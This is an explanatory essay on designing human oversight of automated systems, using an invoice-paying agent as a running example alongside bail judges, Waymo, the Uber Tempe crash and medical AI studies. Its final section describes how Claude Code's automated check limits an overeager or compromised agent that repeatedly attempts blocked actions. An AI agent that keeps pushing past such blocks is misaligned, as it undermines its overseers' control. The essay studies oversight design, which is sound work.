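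The participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution to the result and contact with colleagues. Faas and colleagues didn't measure whether meeting these wishes would help reviewers catch more errors. But a reviewer who sees the job as pointless is unlikely to do it well for long, and a weekly meeting to compare difficult invoices would take little time.

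### Who takes the blame?

If a company gives reviewers responsibility without these conditions, it may have someone to blame but little protection. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

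One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made serious mistakes, but a light on the control panel led them to believe that a valve had closed, when it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. A clerk whose name is on a payment approval is in a similar position when managers have chosen a workload that allows 43 seconds per payment and a screen that reads "all checks passed".

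The best reply to Elish's argument is that some operators do deserve blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two cases. In one, people follow a system without checking readily available evidence against it, which the paper links to negligence. In the other, they follow the system even though they know of that evidence. A clerk who had the old and new account numbers side by side, enough time and the authority to hold the payment can't fairly blame the agent. This reply limits Elish's argument without refuting it, because it applies only when the operator had real control.

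Records often don't show whether a reviewer checked carefully. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a log containing only "accept" or "reject" looks the same for a careful review and a rubber stamp. To judge a payments clerk fairly, a company would also need to know what was on the screen, how many payments were waiting and whether anyone had told the clerk to hurry.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring oversight can therefore legitimise a flawed system, since officials can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the system is good enough to use. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites Green for the finding that oversight often becomes a matter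 of procedure.

In the payments example, suppose the company is considering a cheaper agent that gets 4% of payments wrong, and managers accept it because a person will review every payment. If reviewers catch half the errors, 2% of payments still go out wrong, twice as many as with the present agent and no review.

Imperfect oversight can still do a lot of good. With the present agent, the same reviewers prevent an average of $10,000 in losses a day. In decisions about people, a reviewer may also be the only person who will listen to someone the system has treated unfairly, and abolishing the oversight requirement wouldn't improve the system. Green's proposal partly accounts for this by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, before relying on their oversight.

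## When do human overrides make results worse?

An operator who wrongly steps in can turn a good result into a bad one, whereas a reviewer who misses an error leaves the result as it would have been without review. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US transport accident investigators, describes a case from Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, without crashing.

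Operators can also reject a sound output, replace it with a worse one, misread what the system is doing, or redirect it to the wrong goal.

### The test for a yes-or-no decision

When a person and a system disagree about a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right. Suppose they disagree in n cases and the person is right in a share r of them. If the person always prevails, this adds a correct decision in r · n cases and loses one in the other (1 − r) · n, for a net change of

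n · (2r − 1)

Overrides improve results only if more than half of them are right. If a person overrides the system in 100 cases and is right in 40, the system would have been right in the other 60, so the overrides lead to 20 fewer correct decisions.

Someone with a good overall record can still fail this test. Take an expert who is right 90% of the time, working with a system that is right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the expert will be right in only about a third of their disagreements. Such an expert can still improve the results, but only by being selective about when to override. (With more than two possible answers, both can be wrong. An override then swaps one wrong answer for another, which doesn't affect the count.)

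The threshold moves when the two kinds of mistake have different costs. If a right override saves G and a wrong one costs C, overriding is worthwhile on average when

r > C / (C + G)

In the payments example, a wrong payment costs $4,000 and holding a correct one costs $20, so the threshold depends on whether the person is overriding a decision to pay or a decision to hold.

| Agent's decision | Person's override | Saved if the person is right | Lost if the person is wrong | The person must be right in more than |
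|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Hold | $4,000 | $20 | 0.5% of cases |
| Hold | Pay | $20 | $4,000 | 99.5% of cases |

The company's reviewers catch 2.5 wrong payments a day and hold about ten correct ones, so they are right in a fifth of their disagreements with the agent. Their overrides reduce the number of correct decisions but still save the company about $9,800 a day, before the cost of the reviewers' time.

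### Judges and screeners against risk scores

Some of the best evidence on real overrides predates today's AI models and concerns simpler scoring tools. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges often overruled its recommendations.

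A judge who overrules the algorithm may want to release more people, which isn't a mistake about any particular defendant. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

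Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

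*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge's decisions differed from a risk tool's recommendations in 30% of cases when the judge didn't see them and about 25% when the judge did. Seeing the recommendations made no significant difference to the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Following the tool every time would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

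The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail in about 37% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25% when not shown the tool's advice. The tool may have ranked defendants reasonably well but used the wrong threshold for recommending cash bail. Angelova and colleagues deliberately removed such differences in threshold from their comparison.

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did well in harder conditions, when a fault caused their tool to display some wrong risk scores. They decided which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined whether screeners followed the errors. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation if the true score was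 higher, compared with about 30% of the others.

The tool flagged the highest-risk calls for investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the flag. Screeners investigated 66% of all flagged calls but only 57% of those flagged by mistake, so they overruled wrong flags more often than right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still look up the original records, which were correct, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The "true" score is itself only a prediction, but investigators also opened cases for more than half of the families in that middle range whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

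### Experiments that pair people with AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 laboratory experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The pair beat both when the person was the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

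That last figure is evidence about overrides in particular because, in over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Someone who always accepted the AI's answer would score as well as the AI, so if the pair scores lower, the person's overrides must have done more harm than good.

One of the experiments tested people on two tasks, each with an AI that was 73% accurate. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help, four points below the AI alone. In classifying bird photographs, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI's help. The four-point loss on hotel reviews would result if people overruled the AI on a fifth of the reviews and were right in 40% of those cases.

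Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found the same pattern in 420 papers. As of 26 October 2026, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, pairs did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task, although this is only a correlation. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison also slightly overstates how much worse the pairs did, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have benefited from luck.

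Newer examples come from medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly beat the AI working alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the study's counts imply that the AI alone would have scored about 87.5%.

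In 92 cases, either the AI's answer or the physician's first answer was right, but not both, and the physician didn't adopt the AI's answer. The physician was right in 31 of these (34%), so accepting the AI's answer every time would have produced 30 more correct answers. Across all cases where only one side was right, the physician's first answer was right just 22% of the time, so physicians were more likely to reject the AI's answer when their own was right. But even when they judged that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, physicians who rejected it were right only 41% of the time.

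These results may favour the AI more than results from a clinic would. The questions came from public test sets, which the model may have seen in training, and a doctor with a real patient can examine the skin and ask the patient questions.

### Wrong instructions and wrong facts

A mistaken redirection can do more damage than a mistaken override because it can affect everything that follows, not just one decision. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of AI models on 61 difficult published cases, along with a simulated clinician's opinion. When that opinion left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it in their own lists, with a clear drop in 14 of the 21. An expert's opinion made them 20.4 points more likely to include the correct diagnosis,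 partly because they could copy it from the opinion.

On average, the models also echoed about a third of the clinician's recommendations that experts had rated as potentially fatal. The researchers had told the models to do their own analysis, so a clinician could easily mistake an echo for independent agreement. Keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of 20 repeated runs cut the echoed share of potentially fatal ones from 32.1% to 5.3%. Expressing uncertainty in the clinician's message also helped for three of the models. An operator who tells the invoice agent "I think this is a duplicate, but check" may therefore get a more useful answer than one who says "this is a duplicate".

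Operators can also make results worse by interrupting agents that would have corrected their own errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found that agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors without help, often within a few steps. Suppose an operator intervenes on 100 such errors, fixes half of the 48 that would have persisted and prevents recovery from half of the 52 that the agents would have corrected. That leaves 50 failures, compared with 48 without the operator. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found this kind of trade-off when agents received automatic warnings, and more detailed warnings made one model's results substantially worse.

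*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, November 2026) describes three sessions at a US X-ray facility in which one scientist directed a team of Claude agents as they mapped films of tiny crystals. An AI model then reviewed the complete message logs and identified 392 errors that had been corrected. The scientist had introduced 21 of them and the agents 335, while the origin of the other 36 was unclear.

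The scientist's errors were mostly slips, misread status and poor estimates. In one message the scientist named the wrong data folder, and in another gave a measurement setting that was off by a factor of ten. In the third session the scientist said that no data had been collected yet, and the lead agent pointed to the files on disk. Agents caught 19 of the 21 errors. The scientist caught 55 errors that weren't their own, often by looking at plots. For example, the scientist saw that measurements were still 0.05 mm apart, although the agents had confirmed a minimum step of 0.01 mm.

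The log contains only errors that somebody eventually corrected, so 19 out of 21 isn't a detection rate. A wrong instruction from the scientist that everyone followed would not appear in it. The study also covers only one scientist at one instrument. Still, it shows that agents can check an operator's factual claims against files and logs, a safeguard that takes little effort.

### Limiting the damage

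The table of thresholds supports letting any clerk stop a single payment or a whole batch, but requiring more than one clerk's decision to force either through. The Waymo car had already stopped when a single wrong answer set it moving again.

Previewing the consequences of an action can catch slips before they do harm. If a clerk tries to release a blocked invoice, the screen could show "This sends $9,200 to a supplier who received $9,200 for the same invoice number on 3 June." A preview of an instruction should show how many payments the instruction affects, so that a misplaced digit stands out.

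The clerk should also record a reason that someone else can verify, such as "Supplier confirmed by phone at 10:15" rather than "looks fine."

A second review makes sense for costly overrides, but the reviewer has to catch most of the mistakes. Suppose clerks force through 20 blocked payments a month and are right about 19. The 19 correct overrides save $380 in total, and the wrong one costs $4,000. A second reviewer who spends the usual $3 of time on each payment and catches half of the mistakes cuts the average monthly loss from mistakes by $2,000, but the overrides still lose money overall. To break even, the reviewer would have to catch 92% of the mistakes, which would probably take independent evidence such as a call to the supplier.

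Finally, clerks should learn how their overrides turned out. Bail judges can't learn this properly because they never find out what a detained defendant would have done, but the company can settle each held payment with the supplier and record the agent's proposal, the clerk's decision and the outcome. With five clerks reviewing and about 12 disagreements a day, each clerk needs roughly 40 working days to reach 100 disagreements. Even then, a clerk who was right in 40 of them could plausibly have a long-run rate of being right anywhere from 30% to 50%.

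### Does friction deter good overrides?

One objection to forms, signatures and second reviews is that they will discourage people from overriding the system when they should. Accepting a recommendation may already feel safer than rejecting it. In a study of bail judges, Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that an algorithm's recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results are consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame when the algorithm supports their decision. Someone who overrides it loses that protection, and having to sign a statement of reasons exposes them further. Beck and colleagues' experiment also supports the objection, because workers rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, when they had to type a correction.

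Greater scrutiny of decision-makers doesn't necessarily improve their judgement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

Allegheny County's screeners overruled 43% of the mistaken flags even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. This shows that screeners can still make justified overrides when they need approval, but not how many more they would have made without that requirement.

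Given this objection, the invoice company should not require extra forms to hold a payment. The objection is weak for forms to release one, because deterring a justified release costs only about $20. Elsewhere, a hold may do more harm than a release, for instance when hospital software blocks a drug that a patient needs immediately. The doctor should then be able to go ahead at once and explain afterwards. In both settings, feedback should include the overrides people failed to make, or they will learn that it is safest never to disagree.

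### What the system cannot know

An override is most likely to be right when the person has relevant information that the system lacks. If a supplier has just told a clerk that its email account was hacked, the clerk should hold the payment, however good the agent's record is. A clerk who has read only the same invoice as the agent and has a bad feeling about it has weaker grounds for an override, though at these costs holding the payment may still be worthwhile.

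The weaker bail judges showed that extra information doesn't guarantee a good decision. It helps to ask what the person knows that the system doesn't, and whether that knowledge would change the answer in most similar cases.

People sometimes override a recommendation even though they accept the prediction behind it. A judge may accept an algorithm's estimate that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court and still disagree with its recommendation about detention. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a similar point about screeners, who may trust a risk score and still decide against an investigation for other reasons. Comparing how often the human and the algorithm are right can't settle these disagreements, because no later event can show that 20% was too high a risk to accept. Such an override should be judged by who had the authority to make the decision.

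In the payments example, the agent might hold every payment until its due date to earn interest, while a clerk pays small suppliers early because they need the cash. If the company's managers agree with the clerk, they should change the agent's instructions. Otherwise small suppliers will get early payment only when that clerk is on duty.

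## What should happen when nobody answers?

An agent that asks for approval and gets no reply has to do something, even if it only keeps waiting. Its designers need to decide in advance what it will do, because the software can't distinguish between the very different problems that can leave a request unanswered.

The operator may be away, at lunch or on holiday, which a shared calendar could have shown before the agent asked. They may be overloaded and still working through other requests, in which case reminders only add to their workload. They may be unreachable because the network is down. An operator who has fallen ill or asleep may still be logged in. An operator who is present but not paying attention is the hardest to detect, because they may still click "approve" occasionally.

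A deputy can cover for a clerk who is at lunch. If the clerk can't answer because the network has failed, a deputy on the same network can't either. A louder alarm may wake someone who has dozed off, but it won't help someone who has 30 requests waiting.

### Choosing a timeout default

A timeout default is what the system does if no answer comes within a set time. There are five main options.

| Default | Instance in the payments example | What can go wrong |
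|---|---|---|
| Hold | The payment waits until someone answers | The supplier stops deliveries |
| Cancel | The agent drops the payment and closes the request | Nobody remembers to start it again |
| Proceed | The agent pays | A forged invoice goes through |
| Hand to a deputy | Another clerk gets the request | The deputy is away too, or lacks the authority |
| Move to a safe state | The agent stops sending payments, saves its work and reports that it is waiting | A pause that is safe for an hour does damage after a week |

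Holding is the cautious choice for most payments, but it can have a higher expected cost than paying without review. Suppose a $9,000 payment to a supplier of cardboard boxes is due on Friday, and the supplier stops deliveries to customers who pay late. If holding the payment over the weekend has a 20% chance of costing the company $30,000 through a day of lost shipments, the expected cost is $6,000. If one such payment in a hundred is wrong and the company loses the full amount, paying without review has an expected cost of $90.

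That arithmetic seems to favour paying whenever nobody answers, but under the rule in UT Austin's lecture on authorization, software should never treat an unavailable operator as having given permission. One good reason is that a fraudster who knew unanswered invoices were paid could send a forged one late on a Friday, or send a hundred at once to keep the reviewer busy. Paying the fraudster wouldn't keep the boxes coming either, since the real supplier would still be unpaid.

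The company can follow the rule and still pay on time. Managers could decide in advance that the agent may release payments under $10,000 to accounts the company has paid before, if a delay would stop deliveries. The agent would then be acting on standing permission from a person rather than treating a missing reply as approval. For a payment to a new account, the better default is to hold the money and tell the supplier why it will be late.

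For a moving vehicle, holding can mean stopping in the road. A car that stops at a junction and waits for instructions is unlikely to hit anyone, but it may block an ambulance. To reach a safe state, a car usually has to drive to a place out of traffic.

### How long does one reviewer take to answer?

A time limit makes sense only if reviewers can normally meet it. Suppose the company's automated checks refer doubtful payments to one reviewer, who handles an average of 20 an hour, or one every three minutes. This reviewer might seem able to keep up comfortably with 18 requests an hour.

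Queueing theory shows otherwise. If λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour and μ is the number the reviewer can handle per hour, then

mean time to an answer = 1 / (μ − λ)

share of requests that take longer than t = e^(−(μ − λ) · t)

With 18 requests arriving per hour and a capacity of 20 per hour, the mean time to an answer is half an hour. A ten-minute limit is a sixth of an hour, so e^(−2/6), or about 72%, of requests exceed it.

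| Requests per hour | Share of the time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to an answer | Share over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 19% |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 72% |
| 24 | 100% | Keeps growing | Approaches 100% |

These times include the review itself. The delays arise because requests come in clumps, some take much longer than others, and a reviewer can't use idle minutes to work on requests that haven't arrived yet. When 24 requests arrive each hour, the reviewer falls behind by about four an hour. After an eight-hour day, about 32 requests are waiting, and the newest won't be finished for more than an hour and a half.

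The formulas rest on several assumptions. Requests arrive at random and independently of one another. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. The reviewer takes requests in order without breaks, every request stays in the queue until answered, and the rates stay constant long enough for the queue to settle.

Some of these assumptions are pessimistic. If every review took exactly three minutes, the mean response time at 18 requests an hour would drop from 30 minutes to 16.5. If the software withdrew requests after ten minutes, the rest would wait less. But ignoring breaks is optimistic. At ten requests an hour, about ten requests build up during an hour's lunch, and the reviewer needs roughly another hour to clear them.

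This reviewer could take only about two requests an hour and still answer 95% of them within ten minutes. Adding a second reviewer who shares the same queue works far better. With 18 requests an hour between them, the mean response time falls to less than four minutes, and only about 6% of requests take longer than ten. A company that keeps its one reviewer busy 90% of the time saves a salary, but most of its payment requests will time out and get the default outcome.

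The assumption most likely to fail in an emergency is that requests are independent. If the bank changes its file format and the agent can't read any of the replies, hundreds of requests may arrive in the same minute. The average rate over a normal month is then almost useless for predicting the delay.

### San Francisco, December 2025

Waymo's driverless taxis faced this problem on Saturday, 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's filing to California's Public Utilities Commission (2026), a car that has asked holds by default until someone answers.

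For the first few hours this worked. Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for confirmation, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and began to park its cars or call them back.

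Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. Reports of 1,500 stranded robotaxis confuse these stops with cars. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo stressed that the total also includes stops caused by other drivers and ordinary traffic, so it doesn't measure how many cars were waiting for an assistant.

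The company at first refused to give the number, calling it a trade secret. It disclosed the number after a judge reprimanded it, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site that covered a city hearing on the outage in March 2026. At that hearing, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It declined to say how many it had per car on the road, or how long its cars had blocked traffic.

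SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 Waymo cars that someone had to retrieve by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The emergency line was overloaded as well. The city's emergency managers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. A city supervisor contrasted that wait with state law's 30-second requirement. The company's escalation line therefore failed at the same time as the process it was meant to back up.

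Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports this view. The outage had begun hours before, and the cars kept working until too many of them sent requests for help at once. Waymo then took almost an hour to suspend the service. A company representative told the hearing that Waymo did not cancel trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely.

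Waymo attributes the slow answers to the backlog, but a power cut can also make operators unreachable. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks. Adding assistants would not help a car that can't contact them. Helping cars one at a time may also have limited effect, because some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, as Stanford CIS pointed out.

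Waymo has since made two changes supported by a queueing formula. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that managers can act before a backlog builds up. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This lets cars cross more junctions without confirmation, so it is an improvement only if the confirmations rarely prevented mistakes.

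It also applies only to power cuts. In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### An escalation ladder

If nobody answers the first request, the software can try other people before it applies the final default. An escalation ladder is a fixed list of whom it tries, in what order and for how long. If the bank's last transfer of the day leaves at 4 p.m., the payment for cardboard boxes might use this ladder.

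| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | The request goes to the clerk on duty and shows the deadline and the default |
| 2:10 | The software phones the clerk |
| 2:20 | The request goes to a deputy, who has to accept it |
| 2:35 | If the deputy has not accepted, the request goes to the finance manager |
| 3:30 | If nobody has decided, the final default applies |

The company sets these times by working backwards from 4 p.m. The last half hour leaves time to carry out the default, which might include phoning the supplier. The manager gets the longest period because they may be in a meeting and will need time to understand the case.

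The 2:10 follow-up is a phone call because a second email would also fail if the clerk's email is down. The deputy needs a working login and the authority to release $9,000, and companies tend to discover that one of these is missing only during a real absence or a drill.

If each of the three people independently has a 10% chance of not answering, the final default would apply to one request in a thousand. But if all three work in the same building, a fire alarm could make them unavailable at the same time, so at least one person on the list should work somewhere else.

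The escalation ladder also has to suit the reviewer's workload. At 18 requests an hour, a ten-minute limit would trigger a phone call for about 72% of requests, and the reviewer would spend the afternoon taking calls. When the reviewer is overloaded, the software should send new requests straight to the deputy and put the most urgent ones first.

Answers can also arrive too late. If the clerk comes back at 3:40 and clicks "approve" after the software has told the supplier to expect the money on Monday, the software should reject the approval and show the clerk what has happened since. Otherwise the default and the approval may both take effect.

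### Checking that someone is there

The ladder starts only when the agent has a question, but a person whose job is to watch may stop responding long before that. Many ships have a well-tested way to detect this, an alarm on the bridge that checks whether the officer on watch is responsive. *Resolution MSC.128(75)*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, sets the standard for these alarms.

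The alarm stays quiet for a set period of 3 to 12 minutes, then shows a visual signal on the bridge. If the officer doesn't reset it within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge. After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds wherever the back-up officer or the captain is. A further stage alerts other crew members, but ships without passengers can leave it out if the previous alarm also sounds everywhere those crew members are.

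With the longest setting, an officer who collapses just after resetting the alarm could be unconscious for twelve and a half minutes before the alarm reaches anyone else. At 20 knots, the ship would travel about four nautical miles in that time. With the shortest setting it would travel a little over one, but the officer would have to respond to the alarm up to 20 times an hour. A payments company faces the same choice between detecting an absence quickly and interrupting people who are working.

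A reset proves that the officer is awake, but not that they are keeping a lookout. Kashyap notes in *BNWAS requirements* that the officer can reset the alarm only from a place on the bridge with a proper lookout, so they must at least be somewhere they can see out. The alarm also has to be on, and some versions have an automatic mode that turns it on only when the autopilot is steering. Lloyd's Register reports that the IMO has advised ships not to use this mode.

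Cars have much less time. United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver's constant attention. When the driver has to take over again, the system issues a takeover request, which must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system slows the car in its lane with the hazard lights on until it stops. Except in a severe failure, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts slowing the car.

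The regulation calls this a "minimum risk manoeuvre". Some risk remains, because a stationary car on a motorway is still dangerous. The car also monitors the driver between requests. It gives a warning if, in the past 30 seconds, it has detected fewer than two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must ask the driver to take over.

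The designers of the ship and car systems set a time limit for each step and assumed that the person might never respond. In the next case, the designers relied on the person at the one moment when the system gave no signal.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

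| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looks down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Looks down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks down |
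| 1 | Continues to suppress braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looks at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. It made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions. It therefore couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

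Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took control, but the operator got no signal that the second had begun. When it ended, the system calculated that it couldn't avoid the crash within its braking limits, and its design did not allow it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

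The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving, glancing down 23 times in the last three minutes. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react, and the NTSB concludes that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator took control three seconds after the system sounded a warning that it was about to disengage. Uber's system sensibly handled handovers it could foresee, such as those at the edge of its map. It gave an early alert, then another alert and a gradual slowdown if the operator did nothing.

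But an alert 1.2 seconds before the crash would have come too late for a person who needs three seconds to respond. Even with maximum braking, the car would have taken 2.1 seconds to stop. By the time the system recognised the emergency, handing over to a person could no longer prevent the crash, so the only useful default was for the car to brake at once.

The Volvo had come with a system that did this. Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. The car's automatic brakes avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

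Uber had also removed a human safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, its test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record events. To run more cars, the company then gave both jobs to one person, with a simpler tablet to help. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of this operator before the crash.

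The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Watching a television show is a deliberate choice and shouldn't be excused as an ordinary lapse of attention, but the investigators called long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it seldom fails. The operator had completed the same route in automated mode 73 times.

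When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car. If the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The car no longer waited a second before braking, and it braked hard even if it could only reduce the force of a crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms from these changes, though it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45.

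For the invoice agent, the closest equivalent to Uber's one-second delay without an alert is a payment that the software flags as suspicious but sends after a short delay unless someone objects. The delay doesn't help if nobody is notified. If the reviewer is notified but won't have time to read the message before the payment goes out, the software should block the payment itself.

### Agents that run unattended

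Some agents work when there is nobody to ask. In an example from Anthropic, the self-driving technology company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished code in the morning. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode therefore needs a sensible way to handle a blocked action when nobody is available.

After a block, the agent usually tries a safer way. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic describes these limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want, because it is overeager or because an attacker has compromised it.

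The two limits catch different patterns. At the 0.4% false alarm rate Anthropic reported in March, three false blocks in a row would happen by chance about once in 16 million tries if they were unrelated. They will often be related, because an agent may try three versions of the same harmless command, but three in a row is still a good reason to ask someone. The limit of 20 catches an agent that mixes blocked actions with permitted ones. It could also stop a harmless agent on a very long job, since 5,000 harmless actions would produce an average of 20 false blocks.

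Going back to manual approval works only if someone is at the screen. Developers can also start Claude Code from a script in "headless" mode, which has no interface to ask through. In that mode, Claude Code terminates when it reaches either limit. Continuing would mean trusting the agent just when its behaviour had become suspicious, and waiting would leave it stuck, because nobody could see its question.

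Terminating the run when nobody answers is a reasonable default for coding work, where the worst result is often an unfinished job. But abruptly stopping an agent that pays invoices could leave a payment half recorded.

The person who arrives in the morning also needs more than a message that the job failed. UT Austin recommends that blocked software return a short packet with the reason it stopped, the state of things at that moment, and a proposed next step that it has prepared but not carried out. For the invoice agent, this might read:

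> The workflow stopped at 2:14 a.m. after three payments to the same new account were blocked. 212 payments were sent and confirmed by the bank, none are uncertain, and 38 are waiting. The proposed next step is to phone the supplier about the account and release the other 35.

A clerk could act on that within a few minutes, but that would be too late for any of the 35 payments that were due at 6 a.m. The agent should therefore prepare payments with early deadlines the afternoon before, while somebody is there to answer.

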